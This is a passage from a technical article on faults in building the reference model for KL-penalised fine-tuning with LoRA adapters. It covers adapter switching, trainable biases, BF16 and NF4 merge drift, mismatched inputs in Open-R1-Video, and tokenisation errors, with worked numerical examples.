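The manual's current advice is therefore risky on an older installation. Leaving out `peft_config` is the documented way to continue an adapter in 1.10.0, but in 0.15.2 the same call compares the policy with the raw base model. Of the three remedies, merging before the trainer receives the model depends least on the version, because the reference is the merged SFT model under both the old rule and the new one. The third remedy, naming a reference adapter, is no longer an option in 1.10.0, so scripts that use it should fail with an unknown-argument error after an upgrade.

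TRL's GRPO code changed in a similar way. The 2025 constructor that Hui-design adapted made a full copy of the model whenever the user passed no `peft_config`. For an SFT model with its adapter already attached, that copy was a correct reference and took up 14 GB. A later revision checks instead whether the model has an adapter and, if so, switches the adapter off to get the reference rather than making a copy. This saves the 14 GB, but the same script then gets the raw base model as its reference instead of the SFT model.

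### Other frameworks

PyTorch's manual lists DPO as a use for torchtune's `disable_adapter` function. The function takes only the model as an argument, so it can't switch to a stored SFT adapter. The checkpoint that a user loads as the base must therefore already include SFT.

Axolotl, a fine-tuning tool built on Hugging Face's libraries, leaves the choice to TRL by default. The code change *feat: enable trl's autounwrap* makes it pass no reference model when a run uses an adapter, unless the user sets `rl_adapter_ref_model`. With that option, Axolotl loads the model a second time. Without it, the reference depends on the installed version of TRL. Axolotl logs that it is passing no reference, but only at debug level, which most users never turn on.

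The DPO example from Unsloth, a library that speeds up fine-tuning, avoids the problem. It loads `zephyr-sft-bnb-4bit`, a complete model that has already been through SFT, adds a new rank-64 adapter and sets `ref_model=None`. This is the setup that the second remedy produces, and the reference is right as long as the user keeps the new adapter. Replacing the model's name with the name of an SFT adapter would make the reference wrong.

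OpenRLHF takes a different approach for PPO. For version 0.10.2, OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* lists a separate group of command-line settings for the reference, beside those for the policy, the value model and the reward model. The user therefore configures the reference explicitly, and the launch command records those settings, though the user can still specify the wrong checkpoint.

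## Trained parts that switching off the adapter does not undo

Switching off the adapter recovers the exact reference model only if training changes nothing outside the adapter. A plain LoRA run meets this condition because PEFT freezes the base weights. But several options train other parameters, and some pipelines merge the adapter into the base weights during the run.

### Bias terms

Many linear layers add a vector of constants, the bias b, to their output. With a LoRA adapter, such a layer computes

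W₀h + b + (α/r) · B(Ah)

PEFT's `bias` option controls whether b can train. The default, `none`, keeps it frozen. Setting the option to `lora_only` trains the biases of layers that have an adapter, and `all` trains every bias in the model. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the manual page for the method, warns that after either kind of bias training, a model with its adapters disabled no longer gives the base model's output. The optimiser changes b itself, so the reference pass uses the trained value.

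Suppose the gap between two tokens' logits starts at 2, and training adds 0.5 through the adapter and 0.3 through a bias:

| | Logit gap | Probability of the likelier token | KL from policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 2.8 | 0.943 | 0 |
| Intended reference | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.022 |
| Adapter-off reference | 2.3 | 0.909 | 0.008 |

The measured KL is about a third of the true KL because training the bias changed both the policy and the reference model. A trainable trunk in a Hydra model causes the same error on a larger scale.

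The effect of the option to train biases depends on the model's architecture. Llama 3's linear layers have no biases, so the option changes nothing there. Qwen2.5-7B has about 129,000 biases, all in its attention layers. An experimenter who wants to train them could save the original values, which take up about 0.26 MB at 16 bits, and swap them in for each reference pass.

PEFT also has a `lora_bias` option, which is easy to confuse with `bias`. It adds a new bias to the adapter's B matrix, so switching off the adapter also switches off that bias.

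### Fully trained modules and new tokens

Some runs train a whole module alongside the adapter, most often the embedding table or the output head. PEFT's `modules_to_save` option does this while preserving the reference. According to PEFT's *FIX*, the note for code change 2220, the option copies the original module for an adapter to train. The original stays in the model, inside the same wrapper. When PEFT disables the wrapper, the model "uses the original weight" (PEFT, *FIX Multiple adapters and modules_to_save*).

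That second change also affects runs that switch between a policy adapter and a reference adapter. Before the change, switching to an adapter without its own copy of the module raised an error, but PEFT now falls back to the original module. So if SFT trained the embedding table but the reference adapter's file doesn't include it, the run continues with a reference that combines SFT's adapter matrices with the pretrained embeddings.

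A script can lose this protection by unfreezing a module itself:

```python
# Safe: PEFT trains a copy and keeps the original table
config = LoraConfig(target_modules="all-linear",
                    modules_to_save=["embed_tokens"])
model = get_peft_model(base, config)

# Unsafe: the optimiser changes the table that the reference also reads
model = get_peft_model(base, LoraConfig(target_modules="all-linear"))
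model.get_input_embeddings().weight.requires_grad = True
```

In torchtune, training a module's full weights changes the reference model, however the script sets the module up. According to PyTorch, `disable_adapter` switches off only modules that declare adapter parameters. An ordinary embedding table or output head declares none, so the reference pass uses its trained weights.

PEFT's function for preparing a quantised model for training leaves the embedding weights frozen, although its docstring could suggest that PEFT trains them by default. The docstring lists "making output embedding layer require grads" as one of the steps, but this applies to the values that come out of the embedding layer, which need gradients when the trainer saves memory by recomputing activations. According to the same docstring, the function freezes the base layers.

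For new tokens, PEFT offers `trainable_token_indices`, which trains only the chosen rows of the embedding table. Hugging Face's example adds two tokens that mark the start and end of a model's reasoning. PEFT stores the trained rows with the adapter, and disabling the adapter restores the original rows.

The original rows of a new token are only the starting values that the table received when the script enlarged it, though. The reference has never learned to use the token. If it gives the opening marker a probability of 1 in 32,000 and the policy learns to produce the marker with a probability of 0.9, the log-ratio is 10.3. With k1 in the reward and β = 0.05, each marker then costs 0.51 of reward. Running SFT with the markers first, and merging the result before reinforcement learning, would give a reference that expects them. (A separately loaded reference whose vocabulary lacks the tokens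 has a different problem, which belongs with input mismatches.)

| Trained part | Where PEFT keeps the trained values | Original back when the adapter is off? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Adapter | Yes |
| Biases under `all` or `lora_only` | Base layer | No |
| Bias from `lora_bias` | Adapter | Yes |
| Modules in `modules_to_save` | Copy beside the original | Yes |
| Rows in `trainable_token_indices` | Adapter | Yes, at their starting values |
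| Weights that the script unfreezes | Base layer | No |

PPO's value head also stays trained when the adapter is switched off, because TRL's wrapper adds it outside the adapter. But it does not change the reference's log-probabilities, because the model computes token probabilities without it.

### Cached values and altered starting weights

Switching off an adapter does not change results the model has already computed. During generation, a language model saves the keys and values that its attention layers produced for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In an example for a LoRA variant that shares this cache with the base model, Hugging Face marks a cache filled with the adapter on as "tainted" and unusable for the base model. If a custom trainer scored the prompt once under the policy and reused that cache for the reference, the reference scores would be wrong, because the prompt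 would have been processed with the policy's weights and only the response with the reference's. Scoring the full sequence in each pass avoids this.

Like PiSSA in the previous section, the CorDA, OLoRA and LoRA-GA initialisations change the base weights before training begins, so switching off the adapter does not restore the starting model.

LoftQ causes a related problem in quantised training. It initialises the adapter to compensate for the error from rounding the base weights. Switching off the adapter removes that correction, so the reference becomes a less accurate version of the model the policy started from, and the log-ratio is nonzero at step 0. Hugging Face recommends considering LoftQ for QLoRA training. This is reasonable for SFT, but a run with a KL penalty then needs a separate reference.

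### Merging and subtracting the adapter

Reinforcement learning pipelines often generate responses in a separate engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, which needs the policy's latest weights. One way to supply them is to add the adapter to the base weights, send the result, and subtract the adapter again. In a February 2025 discussion of a TRL code change that winglian had proposed, the maintainer qgallouedec suggested this sequence:

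```python
model.merge_adapter()         # W <- W + (alpha/r) * B @ A
weights = model.state_dict()
send_to_engine(weights)       # must finish before the next line
model.unmerge_adapter()       # W <- W - (alpha/r) * B @ A
```

The pipeline has to send the weights before it subtracts the adapter, because `state_dict()` returns live tensors, which the subtraction would change. A custom pipeline also has to finish the subtraction before it scores with the reference model, or the "base" weights will include the policy's adapter.

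In exact arithmetic, the last line would restore W₀, but in BF16 both the addition and the subtraction round their results. BF16 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 0.00390625 apart, and those between 0.25 and 0.5 are half as far apart. Take a base weight of 0.5 and an adapter that adds 0.001. The sum, 0.501, rounds to 0.5. Subtracting 0.001 then gives 0.499, which rounds to 0.498046875, so the reference has changed after one cycle.

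If the adapter's contribution stays the same, the next cycle ends at the same value. If it grows as training proceeds, the weight keeps moving:

| Cycle | Adapter's contribution | Weight before | After adding | After subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.498046875 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.498046875 | 0.5 | 0.498046875 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.498046875 | 0.5 | 0.49609375 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.49609375 | 0.5 | 0.494140625 |

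The drift also affects the policy, which uses the same base weight. After the fourth cycle the policy's weight should be 0.505, but the base and the adapter add up to only about 0.499. The engine has received 0.5 every time, so its copy of this weight has not changed. The drift doesn't show up in the log-ratio, because both passes use the drifted base weight and differ only by the adapter's 0.005.

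Most weights are less likely to drift than this one. A base weight of 0.69921875 with a contribution of 0.001 comes back exactly, because the BF16 numbers around it are evenly spaced. Drift mainly affects weights that the adapter moves onto or past a power of two, where the spacing doubles. Small weights are the most exposed. If the adapter adds 0.01 to a weight of 0.001, the sum falls where BF16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so the cycle can change the base weight by about 3%. How many weights drift in a real run, and whether their errors cancel, depends on the model and the adapter.

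There is little direct evidence, and there seems to be no published measurement of how repeated merging affects the KL divergence. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Model merging leads to different output*, a user merged a 32-bit adapter into a BF16 model that turns sentences into vectors of 4,096 numbers. On one sentence, the merged and unmerged outputs differed by 0.046 (root mean square), with individual differences of up to 0.5. A reply said such differences were expected. The user merged once, never subtracted the adapter, and measured no token probabilities, so the result shows that merging error can change a model's output but not that it makes a reference drift.

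### Keeping the base weights intact

A pipeline can avoid the problem by never writing to W₀. It computes W₀ + (α/r)·BA in a new tensor, sends that tensor to the generation engine and then discards it. Doing this one matrix at a time keeps the extra memory small, about 34 MB for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in BF16. The engine still receives rounded weights, but the reference stays exact.

Code that has to merge in place can save each matrix before merging and copy it back afterwards. This restores the weights exactly, whereas subtracting the adapter's update only approximates them. A full backup is as large as a second model, but it can be stored in CPU memory instead of on the GPU. Keeping the base weights at 32 bits also reduces the rounding error from subtraction, because numbers in that format are 65,536 times closer together than in BF16, but the weights take up twice the space.

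Sending only the adapter removes the need to merge. *RL(HF) algorithms with LoRA Support*, a manual page for verl, another open-source reinforcement learning library, describes a `merge` option. When it is `False`, verl transfers only the adapter, and when it is `True`, verl merges the adapter and sends the full weights. The default for the Megatron backend is `False`. According to the manual, merging makes inference faster but synchronisation slower, with "potential precision loss". The page does not explain how the trainer recovers its base weights after a merge, so users who turn the option on have reason to check this.

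The adapter-only route works only if the engine supports it. As of February 2026, verl required merging for SGLang. winglian preferred merging because it works with almost any kind of adapter, whereas vLLM's adapter support did not cover DoRA, a LoRA variant that trains the size and direction of the weights separately.

### Merging into quantised weights

Merging causes a larger discrepancy with 4-bit base weights than with 8-bit ones, according to the reply in the forum thread on merging. To merge into a 4-bit layer, PEFT converts the stored weights to a higher precision, adds the adapter, and quantises the sum again.

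QLoRA's usual 4-bit format, NF4, stores each weight as one of 16 unevenly spaced levels, multiplied by a scale shared by a small block of weights. With a scale of 0.1, three neighbouring levels are 0.0441, 0.0563 and 0.0723. If a weight is at 0.0563 and the adapter adds 0.0075, the sum is 0.0638, which rounds back to 0.0563, so the merged weight does not include the update. Unmerging then subtracts 0.0075, which gives 0.0488, and this rounds to 0.0441. The base weight has fallen by 22% after one merge and unmerge, compared with 0.4% in the first BF16 example. An update of this size is large for LoRA, and smaller ones often leave the stored level unchanged. The reference then stays correct, but the engine generates text from a model that lacks part of the policy's training.

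It is safer to convert a separate copy of the base weights to BF16 and merge the adapter into that, leaving the 4-bit weights unchanged. This can still go wrong. In *Do I need to dequantization before merging the qlora*, another Hugging Face forum thread, a user took `trainer.model.model` to be the base model, converted it and tried to merge the adapter into it. The merge failed because PEFT tried to convert weights that were no longer quantised. The user then realised that PEFT had modified the base model in place, so the object still contained the LoRA layers.

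The same misunderstanding could spoil a reference without raising an error. If a script passes a model called `base` to `get_peft_model()`, `base` then contains the adapter. If the script later uses `base` as the reference, the reference log-probabilities would come from the current policy unless the script switches the adapter off first.

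## References that read different tokens or inputs

The log-ratio compares two scores for one response y to one prompt x. If the reference reads a different input x′, the comparison gains an error term, much as it does when the reference comes from the wrong checkpoint:

log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x′) = [log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] + [log π_ref(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x′)]

The error is the second bracket, the difference between the reference's scores for the two inputs. It makes the optimal policy proportional to π_ref(y|x′) · exp(r(x,y)/β), so the penalty pulls the policy towards the reference's answers to x′, even if the reference has the right weights.

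Most trainers avoid mismatched inputs by putting the prompt and response into one tensor of token ids and passing it to both the policy and the reference model. A mismatch can still arise if the models need inputs besides token ids, or if the reference's scores come from an earlier run or another machine.

### Open-R1-Video

Open-R1-Video is an open-source project that uses GRPO to train Qwen2-VL, which takes images and video as input, to answer questions about videos. While reproducing its results in February 2025, Hui-design found that the trainer gave the video to the policy but not to the reference model.

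The token ids were the same for both models. In a Qwen2-VL prompt, placeholder tokens mark where the video goes, and the pixels travel separately, in a dictionary that the trainer called `prompt_inputs`. The model's vision encoder turns the pixels into vectors, which take the place of the placeholders' embeddings. The trainer passed the dictionary along with the tokens when it scored the policy, but left it out of both versions of the reference call:

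```python
# Policy
get_per_token_logps(model, prompt_completion_ids, **prompt_inputs)

# Reference as a separate model
get_per_token_logps(self.ref_model, prompt_completion_ids)

# Reference with the adapter switched off
with self.accelerator.unwrap_model(model).disable_adapter():
    get_per_token_logps(model, prompt_completion_ids)
```

Qwen2-VL accepts calls without pixels because people also use it for text alone. In that case it keeps the embeddings of the image placeholder tokens, so the reference scored every answer without any visual information. The output had the expected shape, and the run continued. The visible symptom was a KL divergence above zero at the start, when the policy and the reference still had identical weights.

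Suppose the question is about the colour of a car. The starting model gives "red", "blue" and "white" probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 with the video, and 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 without it. The KL divergence for that token is 0.80 at the first step, when it should be 0. Words that don't depend on the video add almost nothing to the KL. If one token in twenty resembles this one, the average KL per token starts near 0.04.

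Averaged over the policy's own samples, the gradient of GRPO's k3 term for one token position is

E[(1 − exp(−d)) · ∇log π_θ] = −Σ π_ref · ∇log π_θ

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. This is the same gradient as for fine-tuning the policy on text from the reference. The faulty penalty therefore trained the policy, with weight β, to imitate a model that answers without the video.

β was 0.04, and Hui-design expected a limited effect for that reason. This is plausible as long as some answers in a group earn more reward than others. If half of them are right, the normalised advantages are about +1 and −1, while the penalty's factor for "red" is only 0.04 · 0.67 = 0.027. But if every answer in the group is right, all the advantages are zero and the penalty supplies the whole gradient. It then makes the policy less confident in an answer that the video supports.

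The fix was to add `**prompt_inputs` to both reference calls. Open-R1-Video merged it by 23 February 2025, and Hui-design reports that the project then saw "performance gains", but gives no numbers. SourcePulse's *Open-R1-Video*, a third-party summary of the repository, lists an increase of 7.1 on LongVideoBench over a baseline without reasoning. The comparison is not between the trainer before and after the fix, so it doesn't show how much the fix contributed.

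Hui-design found the same fault in another project, open-r1-multimodal, where the missing input was an image. A third project, R1-V, passed identical inputs to both models. Comparing token ids would not have revealed the fault in the first two projects, so a check has to cover every argument of the forward pass.

Hugging Face warns that truncating sequences in TRL's DPO trainer may also remove image tokens and cause errors. Such errors at least alert the user to the problem. Hugging Face advises setting `max_length=None` for models that take images as input.

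### Log-probabilities computed in advance

With `precompute_ref_log_probs=True`, TRL's DPO trainer scores the whole training dataset with the reference model before training starts. If the script tokenises the dataset once and uses the result for both models, their inputs match. A mismatch is more likely when someone saves the scores and reuses them in a later run with different preprocessing.

Truncation is an easy setting to change between runs. TRL's DPO trainer cuts sequences to 1,024 tokens by default and keeps the start. With a prompt of 700 tokens, only 324 response tokens remain. Suppose an experimenter stores the reference's totals under this limit and then trains with a limit of 2,048. The models are identical, and every response token has a log-probability of −1. At β = 0.1:

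| Preferred response | Rejected response | Scaled margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | 300 tokens | 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| 500 tokens | 300 tokens | −17.6 | 17.6 | 0.100 |
| 300 tokens | 500 tokens | 17.6 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

In the second row, the policy's total covers 500 tokens and the stored total covers 324, so the log-ratio of the preferred response is −176. The pair gets twice its proper weight and will keep most of that weight until the policy has widened the gap by well over 100 nats. The pair in the third row has no influence on training. The policy therefore learns mostly from pairs in which the longer response was preferred, and will probably learn to produce longer answers.

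The code ran only because the experimenter stored totals. If they had stored one number per token, subtracting a list of 324 values from a list of 500 would have raised an error.

A changed chat template is harder to notice because the response may keep the same number of tokens. TRL applies the template automatically to datasets that contain lists of messages, but not to plain text. If a script computes the reference scores on plain text and a later run trains on messages, the policy reads role markers that the reference did not. Only the difference between the errors for the two responses in a pair affects the DPO loss, so the errors cancel if the missing markers lower both reference scores by 5.

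Methods that treat responses one at a time have no such protection. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, propose a method, QRPO, that fits the policy to an absolute reward for each response. In its offline form it scores every response in the dataset under the reference before training. The loss for one response is

L = (R_q − β · log Z − β · d)²

R_q is the chance that a response sampled from the reference earns no more reward than this one. Using this chance as the reward makes Z a known constant. The loss is smallest when

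log π_θ(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + R_q/β − log Z

An error of 5 in the stored reference score therefore moves the policy's target log-probability by exactly 5.

A script that saves scores by row number can also pair them with the wrong responses if someone later filters or reshuffles the dataset. Saving a hash of the token ids with each score would let the script detect changes in order, template or truncation before training.

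### A reference on a separate server

Some pipelines run the reference on another machine and request its scores over a network. If the request contains text instead of token IDs, the server has to tokenise the text again, and the result may differ from the tokens the policy produced.

Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* explains that several token sequences can decode to the same string. A tokeniser chooses one standard split for a string, but a model samples one token at a time and can produce a different split. It might write "unhappy" as "un" and "happy" where the tokeniser would use a single token. The name for this problem, retokenization drift, comes from vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, an article about agents (models that work through many steps and tool calls).

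Suppose the policy and reference are identical and give the two-token version a probability of 0.001 and the single token 0.05. When the policy samples the two-token version, the server scores the single token, and the log-ratio for the word is log(0.001/0.05) = −3.9 instead of 0. With k1 in the reward and β = 0.05, the policy receives a bonus of 0.20 for an unusual split that is invisible in the text.

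Converting text to and from structured messages can change it in more ways. Hugging Face notes that a program that parses a tool call and writes it out again may alter the spacing, the order of the arguments or the capitalization of `false`. A chat template can also change the context. Qwen3's template, for example, omits the reasoning from earlier turns, so a server that applies it to the stored messages may score an answer without reasoning that the policy had in its context.

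Engineers have met this problem mostly when comparing the engine that generates responses with the trainer that scores them. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* lists it first among three causes of log-probability differences when servers exchange text. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) reports that several users independently reproduced a tokenisation divergence in verl. The same problem would affect a reference model behind a text interface, though published measurements of that case seem to be lacking.

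Exchanging token ids fixes this. LMSYS (2026) calls the approach token-in-token-out, meaning that the trainer should evaluate exactly the sequence that the engine consumed and produced. vLLM can return both prompt and response ids when a request includes `"return_token_ids": true`. The trainer can then send those ids to the reference server for scoring, if the server accepts them.

The same weights can score the same tokens differently in different software. Yao, Liu and colleagues ran the same weights in vLLM and in FSDP, a PyTorch system that spreads a model over several GPUs for training. Token probabilities differed significantly, and for certain tokens the probability was 1 in one system and 0 in the other. A policy in FSDP and a reference in vLLM could therefore show a nonzero KL at the start of training, even on identical inputs. Scoring both models with the same software removes this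 source of error.

### Extra and missing special tokens

Chat templates often write the start token into the text, and many tokenisers add a start token of their own. With Llama 3, for example, these two calls give different results:

```python
text = tokenizer.apply_chat_template(messages, tokenize=False)

tokenizer(text, add_special_tokens=False)   # one start token
tokenizer(text)                             # two start tokens
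```

If both models read the doubled token, the log-ratio still compares them on the same prompt, but that prompt differs from their training data. If the policy's code uses the first call and the reference's code uses the second, the contexts differ, and any code that assumes equal prompt lengths will also cut the response in the wrong place.

Matrenok and colleagues describe three faults with the end-of-sequence token, which they met while testing fine-tuned models and trying to reproduce published results.

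- TRL's SFT trainer ignored the end token in the loss whenever the padding token was the same token, as it was in TRL's own examples. The resulting models never learned to stop. TRL has since fixed this.
- Some popular models use one end token in pretraining and another in post-training, but keep the old one in their configuration. Generation then runs past the end of the answer. The paper's example is a group of Magpie-Align models trained with Axolotl.
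- TRL's DPO trainer added an end token after the chat template even if the text already had one. This fault was still present when the paper appeared in 2025.

None of the three necessarily gives the policy and the reference different tokens. The first produces an SFT model that rarely stops, and a DPO or GRPO run may then use that model as its reference. The run would compare the policy with the reference correctly, but the reference would be a bad checkpoint. If the reference gives the end token a probability of 0.001 and the policy learns to give it 0.6, the log-ratio is 6.4. With k1 in the reward and β = 0.05, the KL penalty lowers the reward by 0.32 each time the policy ends an answer properly.

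The other two become mismatches when separate code prepares each model's input. If only the policy's input includes a second end token, and the policy gives that token a probability of 0.001, the log-ratio is too low by 6.9. In DPO this error mostly cancels, because both responses in a pair get the extra token. In reinforcement learning with k1 in the reward and β = 0.05, the error adds 0.35 to the reward of every response that ends, which could train the policy to finish before the length limit.

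The padding problem can recur in custom code. According to Hugging Face, TRL's DPO trainer uses the end token for padding if the tokeniser has no padding token. A script that identifies padding by that token's id will then discard the real end token too. If one model's summed log-probability includes the end token and the other's does not, the log-ratio contains an unmatched term. Building the mask from the sequence lengths avoids this.

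Matrenok and colleagues write that such details cause "non-negligible performance differences", but don't measure the effect of each fault. They also list wrong gradient norms when training splits a batch into parts, unstated sampling settings in evaluations, and unequal budgets for tuning competing methods. They found the most bugs in the libraries that support the most use cases. They also found that DPO's loss, margins and accuracy did not reliably predict how well a model performed afterwards, so normal-looking curves are weak evidence that the inputs were right.

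### Scores that are off by one token

Scoring code must pair the model's output at each position with the next token, then cut off the prompt. If the policy's prompt has an extra start token and the code uses the policy's prompt length to cut both arrays, the reference's scores begin one token too late. Padding at the end can fill in the missing last value, so the arrays still have equal lengths.

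Here are the scores for a response of four tokens under two identical models, ignoring the small effect of the extra start token:

| Position | Policy | Misaligned reference | k1 | k3 | Gradient factor of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | −2.0 | 1.9 | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.98 | −3.48 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1.2 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −1.2 | −0.3 | −0.9 | 0.56 | −1.46 |
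| Mean | | | 0.05 | 0.95 | |

The reference's −0.3 is the log-probability of whatever token follows the response. The true divergence is zero, and the mean of k1 is close to zero because positive and negative errors cancel. k3 is never negative, so its errors can't cancel, and its mean of 0.95 is more than 1,000 times the KL in the healthy GRPO run discussed earlier.

The k1 terms cancel for any set of scores, because each score is added once and subtracted once, except at the two ends. The total is therefore always the first score minus the one after the last, here −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2. For a 500-token response with the same two end values, the mean of k1 would be only 0.0004, so the fault would not be visible in any log.

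The effect of the misalignment depends on the algorithm. DPO uses only the sequence total, so an error of 0.2 changes the scaled margin by 0.02 at β = 0.1. With k3 in the loss, every token gets a wrong gradient. In the example, the penalty pushes down the probabilities of the first and third tokens and pushes up those of the second and fourth, although the models agree on all four.

PPO usually applies the k1 penalty token by token and credits each token only with rewards at its own and later positions. The misaligned array places the reference's log-probability for each token one position too early, so it never affects the credit for choosing that token. At the token's own position, the only part of the penalty that depends on the choice is β · log π_θ. This favours tokens that are unlikely under the policy, regardless of their probability under the reference, and pushes the policy towards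 a flatter distribution.

### Padding, positions and unknown tokens

To score several responses at once, a trainer pads the shorter ones to a common length. An attention mask stops the model from reading the padding. If the code passes the mask to the policy but not to the reference, and the padding comes before the prompt, the reference treats the padding as text. The error depends on the other examples in the batch, because a response batched with a longer one gets more padding. If the log-ratio for the same response changes when it moves to another batch, this fault is a likely cause.

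Left padding can also shift the tokens' position numbers. This has little effect on models such as Llama and Qwen, because their attention depends on the distance between tokens, which a uniform shift doesn't change. GPT-2 has a separate learned vector for each position, so the shift changes its output.

TRL's DPO trainer can avoid padding by joining a batch's sequences into one. According to Hugging Face, this works only with FlashAttention 2 and 3, attention kernels that can keep the joined sequences separate. If a custom trainer joined the sequences but ran the reference with an attention method that ignored the boundaries, the reference would score each response with the preceding examples in its context.

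Added tokens cause problems if the reference comes from a checkpoint that predates them. If a token's id is beyond the end of the reference's embedding table, the lookup fails and the run stops. But many tables have spare rows. Qwen2.5-7B has 152,064 rows for a tokeniser with about 151,700 entries, so a few new ids fall on rows with no learned meaning, and the reference returns a score without an error. A reference server that receives text rather than token ids splits each new token into several ordinary ones, so the policy and the reference score sequences of different lengths. Even a reference with the right rows needs training on the new tokens before it can predict them well, as the previous section described.

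### References that were never trained on the template

A large log-ratio at the start can also come from correct code. A base model may receive the same ids as the policy, role markers included, and still give the response a low probability because that format was rare in its training data. In the earlier example with the answer "Paris", the end marker's log-ratio of 3.40 accurately measured the difference between the base model and the SFT model.

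That makes the base model a poor reference for most purposes, but the tokenisation needs no fix. Loading the SFT checkpoint as the reference removes the difference. This would not have helped Open-R1-Video, where the weights were already identical and the video was missing. The two problems can occur together, so an experimenter who replaces a base reference and still finds a nonzero log-ratio should check the inputs next.

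A poor reference can weaken DPO on pairs where it prefers the rejected response, which Yuan, Yu and colleagues study in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. DPO reduces the gradient for such a pair as soon as the policy does better than the reference, even if the policy still prefers the rejected response. Suppose the reference's log-probability for the preferred response is 20 below that for the rejected one, and the policy has narrowed the gap to 5. At β = 0.1, the scaled margin is 1.5 and the gradient weight is 0.018. If the reference had no preference, the weight would be 0.062. A base model used as the reference could well prefer the rejected response if that response resembles ordinary web text and the preferred one follows an assistant's format.

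## What happens to training when the reference fails

Construction errors vary widely in code but have four effects on training. If the reference shares the policy's weights, the policy has no anchor. If the reference is replaced on restart or part of it trains, the anchor is weak or moves. Dropout and rounding make the anchor noisy. A wrong checkpoint, a switched-off SFT adapter or a missing input anchors the policy to the wrong model.

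### One prompt under each failure

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with reward 0 and B with reward 1, and β is 0.5. The intended reference gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The formula for π* multiplies B's probability by exp(1/0.5) = 7.39 before normalising, so the optimal policy gives B a probability of

0.1 · 7.39 / (0.9 + 0.1 · 7.39) = 0.45

If the code loads the wrong reference, one that assigns each response a probability of 0.5, the same calculation gives 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88. With no reference to anchor the policy, the result is 1.

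The table adds three other cases. With the weak reference, the measured divergence is half the true one, which has the same effect as halving β. The moving reference is the intended one until a single restart replaces it with the finished policy. The noisy reference runs with dropout while the policy does not. As in the earlier example, the noise is 0.1 per token and the reward uses k1. B is 500 tokens long and A is 400. The last column gives the experimenter's intended objective, which is the expected reward minus 0.5 times the KL divergence from the intended reference.

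| Reference | Probability of B at the optimum | Logged KL | KL from intended reference | Intended objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Shared with the policy | 100% | 0 | 2.30 | −0.15 |
| Weak | 86% | 0.79 | 1.58 | 0.07 |
| Moving | 86% | 0.36 | 1.58 | 0.07 |
| Noisy | 33% | 2.37 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Wrong | 88% | 0.33 | 1.68 | 0.04 |

The untrained model scores 0.10 on the intended objective, because it earns a reward of 0.1 and has not moved from its starting point. Four of the five faults therefore leave the policy worse than no training would, even though all four raise the reward above the 0.45 of a correct run. Noise does the least harm. It lowers the target only because dropout in one pass penalises the longer response. If the noise averaged zero for both responses, the target would stay at 45%.

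A wrong reference can also restrict the policy too much. If the reference gives B a probability of 1% instead of 50%, the optimal policy gives B only 7%. Using a raw base model as the reference can similarly suppress behaviour that SFT taught, such as ending an answer.

The intended objective penalizes every nat of divergence from the reference, which makes sense if the reward is only a rough guide to quality. If the reward measures everything that matters, a policy that always gives B is the best one, and losing the reference does no harm. How much a missing reference matters is therefore partly an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from runs that drop the KL penalty on purpose.

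### Why β = 0 can stand in for a shared reference

In GRPO, a shared reference can produce the same updates as setting β = 0, because both make the KL term's gradient zero, as the derivation in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) confirms. If the trainer makes one update per batch and dropout is off, a policy trained with β = 0 changes exactly as it would with a shared reference.

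The evidence is still indirect, because people who set β to 0 usually adjust the other training settings to suit, whereas someone with a shared reference has chosen a learning rate and run length assuming that the penalty works.

None of this applies to DPO. Setting β to 0 makes the loss log 2 for every pair and the gradient zero, so the policy learns nothing. A shared reference instead gives every pair a constant gradient weight of β/2, and training never converges.

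Preference methods that drop the reference by design are not a good substitute either. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes SimPO, which scores a response by its average log-probability under the policy and requires a margin between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. SimPO's gradient weight still shrinks as the policy learns to separate a pair, whereas a shared reference prevents the weight from shrinking. The survey also reports an earlier finding that, without the constraint towards the reference, the policy is prone to severe degeneration through extreme probabilities. This finding fits the algebra for a shared reference better than SimPO's success does.

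### Reinforcement learning without the penalty

The best-known argument for dropping the penalty comes from *DAPO* (2025), which describes a reinforcement learning system for long chains of reasoning. *DAPO* argues that the policy should stay near the initial model in ordinary RLHF, but that this restriction is unnecessary when a model learns to reason at length, because the model has to move far from where it started. The penalty is also less needed because a rule, rather than a learned reward model, checks the final answer.

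The system trained Qwen2.5-32B to a score of 50 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, where a plain GRPO baseline reached 30. The improvement came from five changes, including a looser upper clipping limit and a filter for prompts that the model always or never solves, but removing the KL term was not one of them. The result shows that a large run can succeed without a reference model, but not that removing the reference helped.

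Later work has mostly adopted the argument without testing it much further. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets β to 0 because its model must learn behaviour that the starting model rarely produces, such as stopping its reasoning early. Such behaviour is like response B in the example, where a reference probability of 0.1 keeps the policy at 45%.

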